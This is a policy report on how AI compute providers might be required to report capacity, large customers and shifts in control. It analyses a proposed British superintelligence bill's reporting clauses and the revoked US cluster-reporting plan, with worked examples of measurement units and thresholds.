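# Reporting by AI compute providers: total capacity, large recipients and shifts in control

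## Compute, and who owns, rents out and uses it

Compute is the capacity to perform computations on chips built or configured mainly for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Developers need it to create an AI model and again every time somebody uses the model. A few companies control most of the world's supply, and governments in several countries have tried to make such companies report on it. A British bill of 2026, for instance, would require designated suppliers to file returns (reports in a fixed form) with a public authority at fixed intervals, stating how much compute they have and which large customers get it.

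### What the chips do, and why a few buyers hold most of them

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on a huge number of values at once. Nvidia sells the best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, developers use the chips to do research, to train models on large bodies of data, and to run the finished models for users, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates who buys and uses AI chips.

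Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together in a data centre. Developers often rent them because data centres cost a great deal before they earn anything and large sites are cheaper to run per chip, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help AI regulators.

Most AI compute therefore belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Most of them have several uses for the same hardware. According to Epoch AI, Google can rent a chip to a customer, give it to its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, or use it to choose advertisements. A developer with a single product lacks these alternatives if demand is lower than expected, which is probably another reason the hyperscalers own most of the compute.

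### Four kinds of hold on the same chip

A company can "have" a chip in four ways. It can own the chip, operate it, have a contract to use it, or have the power to cut off someone's use and reassign it. Operating a chip means running the data centre and controlling the accounts through which customers get access. One company may fill all four roles, or they may be split among different companies.

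OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, rent nearly all the compute they use. Google owns compute, uses it and rents it out. SpaceX, the rocket company that took over the AI developer xAI in February 2026, trains its own models and rents capacity to rivals.

Knowing who owns a chip may reveal little about who decides what it does. Outside investors may own part of a cluster through a joint venture, and lenders may hold it as collateral. Epoch AI also notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, and rents it out to its own customers. Microsoft therefore chooses who gets to use chips it does not own.

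SpaceX owns and operates two data-centre complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus and Colossus II, and rents capacity there to Anthropic. According to the *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for SpaceX's 2026 share sale, Anthropic gets the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs and pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the three-year contract on 90 days' notice, so from then on Anthropic is assured of only about three months' further use at any time. SpaceX also tells investors that the structure lets it take the capacity back for its own projects if it needs to.

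Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has described the terms a little differently, calling the deal a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice "thereafter", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. Read literally, that guarantees nine months rather than the six in the filing. Musk also wrote that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release contained no such clause, but left open whether the contract does.

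A regulator who wants to know who controls the chips needs providers to report notice terms as well as customers and their shares of capacity. A list of customers and shares alone would record Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs in the same way whether SpaceX could recall them in 90 days or only in 2029.

A company that rents out compute may also rent it from others. In June 2026 Google, which has one of the largest computing fleets in the world, agreed to rent compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month until mid-2029 to help it meet demand. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) adds that Google could terminate the deal if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by the end of September. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting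 compute to Google and Anthropic.

### Five units for one fleet

A provider can state its capacity in at least five units, and the choice of unit affects which customers look large. For example, a hypothetical provider has 20,000 chips: 10,000 Nvidia H100s, 6,000 Nvidia H200s and 4,000 Google TPUv7s. One customer rents all the TPUs and nothing else.

The conversion requires each chip's peak speed. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (numbers stored in eight binary digits), according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. An H200 has the same peak speed. A TPUv7's is about 2.3 times as high, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

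The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. For each type of chip, the H100e count is the chip's peak rate divided by the H100's, multiplied by the number of chips.

CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM* (2026) lists the H100's power rating as 700 watts. The calculations below assume the same rating for the H200 and 1,000 watts for the TPUv7, a round number chosen for the example.

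| Unit | Arithmetic | Whole fleet | Share of the TPU customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 + 6,000 + 4,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| H100e | (10,000 × 1) + (6,000 × 1) + (4,000 × 2.3) | 25,200 | 36.5% |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 25,200 × 1,979 trillion | 49.9 quintillion | 36.5% |
| Megawatts, chips only | (10,000 × 0.0007) + (6,000 × 0.0007) + (4,000 × 0.001) | 15.2 | 26.3% |
| Megawatts, whole site | 15.2 × 2 | 30.4 | 26.3% |
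| Chip-hours available in 90 days | 20,000 × 24 × 90 | 43.2 million | 20% |

If a law required providers to name every customer with more than 25% of capacity, this provider would have to name the TPU customer under four of the six rows.

**Number of chips.** This is the easiest figure to check, since an inspector could in principle visit and count them. But it counts old and new chips equally. Fortune (2026) reports that Google rents about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which works out at roughly $8,400 per chip per month, while Anthropic pays about $3,800 for the same. Newer hardware or different contract terms might explain the gap, but we can't tell which from the two chip counts.

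**Operations per second and H100e** are the same measurement on two scales, so they have the same faults. Both use peak rates from specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. Both also ignore memory. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e, even though it has 76% more memory than the H100 and 43% more bandwidth for moving data in and out of that memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

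Compute comparisons also depend on the number format. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026, depending on whether one counts 4-bit or 8-bit operations on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

An H100e total also doesn't show whether the chips can work together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Two sites with 100,000 H100e each may be much less useful for a single training run than one site with 200,000.

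Outsiders can measure a data center's electricity through meters and grid connections, and developers often quote it in megawatts. The figure can cover the whole site or only the chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. That is about twice an H100's 700-watt rating, which fits Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a site draws roughly double what its chips draw. Counting only the chips would give 154 megawatts for the same building.

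Electrical power also understates growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's computing power over the same two years at about seventeenfold.

**Chip-hours.** One chip running for one hour makes one chip-hour. The other units measure what a provider has on a given day, whereas chip-hours measure use over a period, so they don't show how many chips a customer had at once. A customer who uses 10,000 chips for one day and a customer who uses 111 chips for a quarter both use about 240,000 chip-hours, but only the first could have attempted anything large. A customer's percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from the hours available or the hours used. Suppose the TPU customer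 ran its chips all quarter while the provider's other 16,000 stood idle half the time. Its share would be 20% of the hours available but a third of the hours used.

Any measure of compute capacity, whatever the unit, depends on when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI mostly counts chips around the time of delivery, but a data centre can take weeks or months after that to switch them on. In a fast-growing fleet, the chips delivered but not yet working could make up a larger share of the total than many individual customers do.

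### Why anyone wants to know

Heim and colleagues' most fully developed reason for reporting is safety. Governments that want to oversee the most powerful models rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them. Because training these models takes so much compute, a provider's records are a second source of information about who could be training one.

Companies that rent out compute often build their own AI models, so a developer may depend on a rival for its compute. By 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Britain were looking into the ties between cloud companies and AI developers.

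National security officials want to know whether a foreign developer is renting chips that export controls would stop it from buying.

Another, broader fear is that power will become concentrated. Andrew Moore, who used to run Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". That may overstate the data centre owner's power, since a large developer usually has several suppliers. But SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82% of its shareholder votes after the share sale, which would give one person control of both a leading developer and a company that rents compute to another.

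These purposes call for different information, so a return designed for one could be nearly useless for another. For safety, the most important information is which company uses the chips and how many it can use at once. An export-control official would care more about that company's nationality and owners, and someone worried about concentrated power would look first for who has the right to cut customers off.

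### What a provider can see of its customers

Providers already have much of the data they would need to report. To bill a customer, a provider has to record which chips the customer had and for how many hours. Drawing on providers' privacy policies and conversations with providers, Heim and colleagues found that customers would find it very hard to falsify this information. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips, Ansari (2026) rates billing records as usable now. A provider could therefore calculate each customer's chip-hours and share of the total without installing anything new.

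Billing records do not show what a customer uses the chips for, but a provider can make a reasonable guess from the pattern of use. Tens of thousands of chips running steadily for weeks on a fast network suggest a training run. But providers typically cannot inspect the customer's code or data, and a customer willing to accept some loss of speed could disguise the pattern.

Resale is a harder problem. When Microsoft rents capacity from a neocloud and rents it out again, the neocloud's invoice names Microsoft, and only Microsoft's books show which company uses the chips. If both providers report that capacity as their own, a regulator who adds up their reports will count the same chips twice.

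The name on an account may not show who is using the compute either. Customers can fake many of the details that providers collect about them, and one group could rent through several subsidiaries. Banks identify the person or company that ultimately owns a risky customer, and Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers may need to do the same. Even then, each provider sees only its own sales. A developer that takes 8% of the capacity of five equal-sized providers has as much compute as one that takes 40% of a single provider, but no single provider's invoices would show the total.

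A company that uses its own chips may not produce an invoice for that use. Epoch AI cannot say whether the hyperscalers devote more of their compute to outside customers, to their own laboratories or to products such as search and advertising. A report that covered only paying customers would miss some of the world's largest users of compute, so "recipient" has to include a provider's internal divisions.

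Any law that requires returns has to specify the unit, the date and which of the four kinds of hold a return must report. It also has to set a threshold, the share of a provider's capacity above which the provider must name a recipient. Finally, it has to give the regulator a way to detect shifts in control, because percentages can also change when control hasn't. For example, if a provider doubles its fleet and keeps the new chips for its own use, every outside customer's share halves even though none of them has lost any chips.

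## The British bill that would require the return

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would require the return and make it a crime to develop AI capable of overpowering the British state. ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

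ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (draft of May 2026) defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who develops one could go to prison for life. The reporting rules are meant to support this ban. The bill treats compute as a "precursor resource" for the government to monitor because compute is an essential and measurable input.

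The clause numbers and wording below come from the May draft, which may differ from the bill Sobel introduced. Parliament lists the bill under a shorter name, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's report on the introduction, quotes the central definition with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities", which could be a revision or a copying slip. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported the day before the introduction that ControlAI had published the bill, so there may be a later version. Parliament may not even have a full text, since MPs can introduce such bills with only a title and a summary, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business.

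### Which companies would have to file

Clause 12 makes the Home Secretary responsible for monitoring. A company does not have to file returns until the Home Secretary designates it by sending it a notice with reasons. The Home Secretary must also publish a register of designated companies and review it at least once a year. The Home Secretary can add a company by notice alone, but needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament to remove one, even if the company has sold all its chips.

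The Home Secretary could designate anyone who "produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available" compute in the United Kingdom. "Produces" might cover a chipmaker, and "controls" seems to cover a company that keeps all its chips for its own use. The Home Secretary must give priority to companies "providing a significant national share" of compute, but could also designate smaller ones. The draft doesn't say how large a share is significant.

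The Home Secretary needs the national total to work out a company's share of it, but companies only have to report their capacity after they are designated. The first designations would therefore have to be based on estimates.

The government's figures would help only a little. Its *Compute Roadmap* of 2025 said Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, but a national total doesn't show whose chips the data centres hold. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which is a lot for a public machine but far fewer than the 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The companies most likely to be on a first list are therefore the hyperscalers with British data centres and the larger neoclouds. A big public machine could also be listed, since this part of the bill binds the Crown as well as private companies.

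An earlier ControlAI proposal for Britain drew the line differently. It would have required a licence for any compute provider above 10^17 (100 quadrillion) operations per second. At the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, that is only about 51 chips:

10^17 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50.5

For 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast, the number of H100s needed is about 101. Fifty-one H100s fit in seven standard eight-chip servers. If they used 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as SpaceX's Colossus 1 does, they would draw about 70 kilowatts, or roughly 1/85,000 of the 6 gigawatts.

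A company could have worked out for itself whether it needed a licence, and the government wouldn't have had to know the national total first. But the threshold would have covered many university departments and small firms, and more of them each year as chips got faster. A licence is also a heavier burden than a return, because a company must get permission before it operates. The new bill would require less of fewer companies, but a minister would choose which ones.

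### Two records of who gets the compute

A designated company would have to file the return and keep a register of its recipients. The Home Secretary could use the two quite differently.

| | Register of recipients, clause 12(7) | Return, clause 12(8) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients it covers | All | Those above the prescribed proportion |
| What it contains | Identity, amount of compute, known purpose | Total capacity, large recipients' shares, material changes |
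| When the Home Secretary sees it | On request | At fixed intervals |
| Needs regulations on form and timing | No | Yes |

In some ways the register is more powerful than the return. A developer that spread its use across five providers might fall below the threshold in all five returns, but it would appear in all five registers, and an official who requested them could add up the amounts. However, the official would have to think to request them and recognise the developer if it used a different subsidiary with each provider.

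The register must state the "amount" of compute, but the draft specifies no unit or period, so one company could report chips and another chip-hours. A company must record the purpose only "so far as is known to the provider", and the clause doesn't require it to ask, so many entries could be accurate but contain very little information. Neither the register nor the return would have to include the length of a customer's contract or the notice needed to end it. SpaceX's right to take back Anthropic's chips on 90 days' notice would therefore not appear in either unless the form of the return required it.

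The return adds three things: the provider's total capacity, a regular filing date, and a statement of what has changed. The total is needed to convert an amount of compute into a share of the provider's capacity. Providers would file the return whether or not an official had become suspicious.

Clause 12(10) adds a separate duty for urgent cases. Any provider, designated or not, must tell the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that someone is using its compute for an offence under the bill.

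### What the Home Secretary would still have to decide

If the bill passed, companies would not have to file returns until three further steps were complete. The Home Secretary would first have to make regulations naming compute as a precursor resource. The designations would come next, followed by a second set of regulations, under clause 12(9), setting the intervals between returns, their form and the proportion above which a company must list a recipient.

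None of these steps has a deadline, although the draft gives ministers six months to set up its schemes for self-reporting and whistle-blowing. The Home Secretary "must" name compute, but only "may" make the regulations on returns. A Home Secretary who opposed the returns could avoid requiring them by never setting an interval. The register of recipients would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the regulations on returns.

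Clause 39 puts the regulations on returns under the negative procedure, so they become law unless either House votes them down, which very rarely happens. The proportion could therefore take effect without debate, even though it determines which customers the government learns about. Additions to the draft's list of dangerous AI skills would need a vote in both Houses. A practical argument for the lighter procedure is that ministers could adjust the proportion quickly as the market changes.

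Clause 12(9) refers to "proportions" in the plural, which probably lets the Home Secretary set different thresholds for different kinds of provider. But the power covers only intervals, form and proportions, not what counts as capacity, a recipient or a material change. The Home Secretary could try to define these terms in the notes to the form, but a company could argue that a form cannot widen a duty that Parliament has set.

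### What the wording leaves open

The draft asks for "the provider's total capacity" without saying whether that means capacity in Britain or worldwide. A customer that rents half of a hyperscaler's British chips might rent only 1% of its chips worldwide, so the interpretation determines whether the customer's name appears in the return.

Read literally, "total" means everything the company has. Worldwide figures would also help the Home Secretary, who would have to report to Parliament every year on the global availability and use of compute. But clause 1 describes the purpose as monitoring "within the United Kingdom", and a company becomes a provider only through what it does there. British courts are also reluctant to interpret a law as applying abroad unless it says so. The narrower reading, which counts only capacity in Britain, seems more likely to prevail, and inspectors could check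 that figure. However, it would leave out chips in Texas that a British developer uses from the same provider to train its models. Reporting British and worldwide capacity separately would serve the bill's purposes best, if the Home Secretary has the power to require it.

A provider's own AI division may not have to appear on the register. The register lists the "persons" to whom a company makes compute available, and clause 36 says a person can be an individual, a company, a partnership or another body that the law recognises. A subsidiary belongs on the list because it is a separate company, but a division inside the provider is not a separate person, and it would be odd to say that a company makes compute available to itself. The return instead uses the word "recipient", which the draft doesn't define and which might be broader.

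A company's legal structure could therefore affect whether the return includes its laboratory's share. If a provider ran its laboratory as a subsidiary, the return would show that share. If it then merged the laboratory into the parent company, the entry could disappear even though no chips had changed hands. Officials could not recover the figure by subtracting the listed customers from the total, because the remainder would combine the provider's own use with idle chips and all the customers below the threshold. A company that used every chip itself might report only the total.

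When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and rents them out to a developer, the draft doesn't specify whether the neocloud should list Microsoft or the developer. On the simplest reading, it should list Microsoft. The Home Secretary would then learn the developer's name only if Microsoft were also a designated provider and the developer's share of Microsoft's capacity were above the threshold.

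The bill's definition of a provider covers resellers, so the Home Secretary could trace capacity through a chain of resellers by designating each company in it. The form would then need a line for capacity rented from other companies to avoid double counting.

The draft counts an improvement in an AI system's dangerous skills as "material" if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase. It has no such test for a material change in the distribution of compute, so companies would have to judge for themselves. A cautious company might report every large contract while another reported nothing.

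The comparison with "the last return" could also miss temporary changes. A customer might take most of a provider's chips for six weeks and give them back before the next return is due. With enough chips, that could be a significant training run, but a provider that compared only the two dates would find no change. The words "any material change" could cover a temporary increase, but a provider could argue that they don't. Even a change that clearly counts would reach the Home Secretary only with the next return, which might be months away.

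The word "distribution" also fails to cover a change in who controls a customer. When SpaceX took over xAI, a provider renting chips to xAI would still have had the same customer with the same number of chips, so the distribution of its compute would not have changed. The draft also lacks a rule for adding together customers under common ownership, though bank regulators have had one for decades. Without such a rule, a group could keep each of its subsidiaries just under the threshold.

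### Checking a return and punishing a false one

A company that breaks a requirement of clause 12 "without reasonable excuse" would face a civil penalty under clause 21. The penalty must be proportionate to how serious the failure was and how long it lasted, and must take account of any foreseeable contribution to the risk of superintelligence. The draft sets no maximum for this penalty, names nobody to impose it and provides no appeal. It does cap the corporate fine for the main offence, developing superintelligence, at £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

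Because of the gaps in the wording, a company would seem to have a reasonable excuse if it reported only its British capacity when the Home Secretary wanted the worldwide figure, or if it left out its own laboratory.

Clause 19 would make it a crime to give false or misleading information, or to destroy, alter or conceal records, with intent to hide something relevant to the bill. The maximum sentence would be two years in prison, a fine or both. The prosecution would have to prove intent, so a careless mistake in a return would lead at most to the civil penalty.

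Clause 25 lets the Home Secretary send inspectors to a designated company without suspecting it of anything. They could enter its business premises at a reasonable time, examine equipment and records, take copies and demand explanations. This is probably the strongest part of the scheme, because an inspector could compare the return with the company's bills or count the chips in a data hall. Anyone who obstructed the inspector or refused to cooperate could go to prison for up to two years.

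The inspection clause appears to contain a numbering mistake. It allows inspections of anyone with duties under clause 12(7), (8) or (9), but 12(9) gives the Home Secretary the power to make regulations and places no duty on a company. The drafters may have meant 12(10), the duty to report suspicions. As the clause stands, an undesignated provider that ignored this duty could be inspected only if the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect one of the bill's main offences.

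### Who could use the information

Clause 12(12) allows the information to be used only to carry out functions under the bill and to investigate or prosecute offences under it. Clause 37 repeats this limit and extends it to whatever inspectors find.

These limits would prevent the Home Office from sharing returns with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in Britain, or with officials who enforce export controls. If a return showed that one developer had come to depend on a rival for most of its compute, the Home Office could not pass the return to the CMA for a merger review or a market investigation.

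Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement work to another public authority, which could in principle be the CMA. But the CMA would then be enforcing the superintelligence ban, under the same limits on use. The power to delegate also doesn't cover the returns, because it applies only to the enforcement part of the bill and the returns are in the monitoring part.

The CMA can already require companies to produce documents for its own inquiries, and the bill's limits apply only to information obtained under it. The CMA could therefore probably ask a provider directly for its billing records, and perhaps for the register of recipients that the bill would require the provider to keep. But it would have to know what to ask for without having seen the return that might have prompted the request.

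A strict limit makes sense because a list of a provider's largest customers is commercially valuable, and companies may report more candidly if they know the list won't be used in an unrelated case. But the limit leaves three of the four reasons for wanting such information (competition, export control and concentrated power) largely outside the bill. The bill addresses concentrated power only where the concentration of compute is relevant to superintelligence. The public would learn even less, since the bill requires the government to publish the names of designated providers but not those of their customers.

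The limit is looser for foreign governments. Clause 35 would let the Home Secretary share material from the annual international report with them if doing so would help reduce the risk from superintelligence. A foreign government could therefore receive findings based on the returns that the CMA could not use.

### The case for the bill and the government's answer

Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, and that one built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". If so, the danger begins during development, and rules that apply only once a product is on sale come too late. A ban also needs a way to detect violations. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel had already called for a system to monitor development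 alongside the ban.

Supporters accept that a British ban would not stop anyone abroad, but they see it as a first step towards an international agreement, which the bill would require the government to seek. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued that Britain should use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue one, because the threat grows while talks are delayed. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

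The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the government must take the possibility seriously. According to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary record service, Narayan has described a policy with three parts: the AI Security Institute builds expertise inside government, private firms test AI systems, and regulators control AI "at the point of use". A medical regulator, for example, deals with AI in medicine.

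Ministers also want AI's economic benefits. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a government minister told the Lords in July that a planned "regulation for growth" bill would help Britain seize AI's opportunities. Clause 14 of the draft that would require the return gives ministers some grounds for concern. It would make it a crime to pursue AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own, including designing and testing other AI systems without a person's approval at each stage. Leading laboratories already give AI a growing share of such work, so the ban would affect current research as well as hypothetical future systems.

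Most of this argument is about the ban, but a government that rejects the ban could still require the return to find out who has large amounts of compute. Regulation at the point of use would not provide this information, because a developer can train a model for months before anyone uses it. A more serious objection is that a British return might reveal little, since most of the world's AI compute is in other countries. Its value would depend a good deal on whether those countries collected the same information and shared it.

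Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government remained open to narrower measures on national security. A month later Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### What happened on 13 November

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth among 28 bills from individual MPs. The Commons usually has time for only the first few, so it almost certainly did not reach Sobel's. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described a Plaid Cymru MP's upcoming debate as the first on the subject. Sobel's bill was also missing from UK Parliament's list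 for 4 December.

The Commons has set aside seven more Fridays for such bills, the last on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). A bill low on the list can go forward without a debate only if no MP objects, which is unlikely when the government opposes it. Unless the government changes its policy, the bill has very little chance of becoming law.

A narrower measure could instead come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for which the government put forward a clause on AI companies in October 2026. Sobel had separately proposed an amendment to the same bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the amendment as a last-resort power to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Ministers using this power would want to know whose work was running in each data centre, but the power would not give them a list of customers.

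The government's October clause could replace the return only if it applied to companies that rent out compute as well as those that build models, and if it let ministers demand information before anything had gone wrong. Even then, a cyber security law would suit single requests better than a regular return. Ministers could more easily justify asking who was using a data centre during an attack than asking every provider, every quarter, for each large customer's share.

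## The American plan for quarterly reports on large clusters

The United States came closer than Britain has to requiring regular reports. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports on powerful AI models and on large computing clusters, groups of chips networked to work on one task. Commerce ran a first survey in January 2024 and proposed a quarterly report that September. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposal became a rule.

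Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Department was to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. Developers of the most powerful models had to report more, including how they protected a model from theft and how it performed in safety tests.

### How large a cluster had to be

The order set a threshold for Commerce to use until it chose its own. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 (100 quintillion) operations a second for AI training, was in a single data centre and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

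Commerce's proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. They only had to be "transitively connected", so if A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Two neighbouring data centres joined by a fast enough cable could therefore count as one cluster under the proposal, rather than two as under the order.

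An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, is about 990 trillion operations a second, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Engineers call this the dense speed, because it leaves out a shortcut called sparsity that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The proposal left it out too. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

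10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000

Such a cluster would draw about 140 megawatts if it used 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as SpaceX's Colossus 1 does. The threshold is a thousand times higher than the one in ControlAI's earlier licensing proposal for Britain. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, would reach about 5% of the American threshold if its chips were as fast as the H100.

The proposal didn't say which number format to use. With 8-bit numbers, about 50,500 H100s would be enough to reach the reporting threshold. Three hypothetical companies illustrate how the format and the way a company arranges its chips affect whether it has to report.

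| Company | Clusters | Peak of each cluster, 16-bit | Peak of each cluster, 8-bit | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of 110,000 H100s | 1.09 × 10^20 | 2.18 × 10^20 | Yes |
| B | One of 70,000 H100s | 0.69 × 10^20 | 1.39 × 10^20 | Only if 8-bit operations count |
| C | Twenty of 45,000 H100s, with no fast links between them | 0.45 × 10^20 | 0.89 × 10^20 | No |

Company C has 900,000 chips, about eight times as many as A, and would report nothing. It might have built twenty sites because no single place could supply enough electricity, not to hide anything. A requirement to report total capacity would cover Company C.

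### The first survey

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys defence industries. On 26 January 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models.

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had said that companies would have to tell the government about models trained with a lot of computing power and about their safety testing, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The survey probably also covered clusters, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later wrote that it had collected information on everything in that part of the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, adds that both compute providers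 and developers answered the survey. BIS later described it as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

Little else about the survey is public. The law behind it forbids the government to publish a company's answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. In September BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is oddly wide for an agency that had just surveyed the industry, though BIS may have been vague to protect what companies had told it.

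### Why a defence law

The law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. For studies of what industry can do, it lets the government demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and security software increasingly rely on AI. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies could build the best models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It also wanted warning of dangerous abilities that hostile states might use.

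Most of this reasoning is about models. BIS said much less about clusters, mainly that it needed to know how many companies had enough hardware to develop such a model. A count of large clusters is enough for that purpose, and who rents them is secondary.

### How the quarterly report would have worked

The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. They would have had to email BIS if they had acquired a cluster above the threshold, had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do either within six months. The emails would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

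BIS would reply to the email with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to send a corrected version. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond but could ask for longer. If BIS had sent its questions on the day of the first email, it could have had full answers within about five weeks.

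The six-month look-ahead is the best part of the design. A company that planned to open a cluster on 1 September would have had to report it on 15 April and again on 15 July, so BIS would have known about it four and a half months before it opened. The British return would cover changes only after they happened.

The plan was weaker at keeping track of clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, but the proposed rule's reporting duty began with acquiring, developing or "coming into possession" of one. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters and could then stop. BIS would have had to keep its own list of clusters from old reports, and might not have known if a company had since sold or closed one.

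BIS's questions had to cover at least four topics:

- current and planned training, and the measures to protect it
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security

None of the topics covers a cluster's location or computing power, although the order required both. BIS could have added them, since the list was a minimum.

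BIS expected reporting to take all the new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, called the quarterly schedule too burdensome and poorly justified. It asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions.

Eighty-three hours does not seem like much for a company with 100,000 H100s, which would cost $2.5 billion at the $25,000 per chip that Rahman assumes. But that is BIS's estimate, and such forms often take companies longer than officials expect. CCIA's better point was that BIS would have had to review a lot of sensitive material every three months. Still, an annual report would be slow for this market. SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease on 90 days' notice, so a cluster could change hands more than once between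 annual reports.

Some supporters wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware in its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024). A registry might have picked up Company C's twenty clusters, depending on where the minimum was set.

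### Clusters without customers

The American plan differed from the British return mainly in that it counted clusters without identifying their users. It had no list of recipients, no percentages and no threshold for a large customer.

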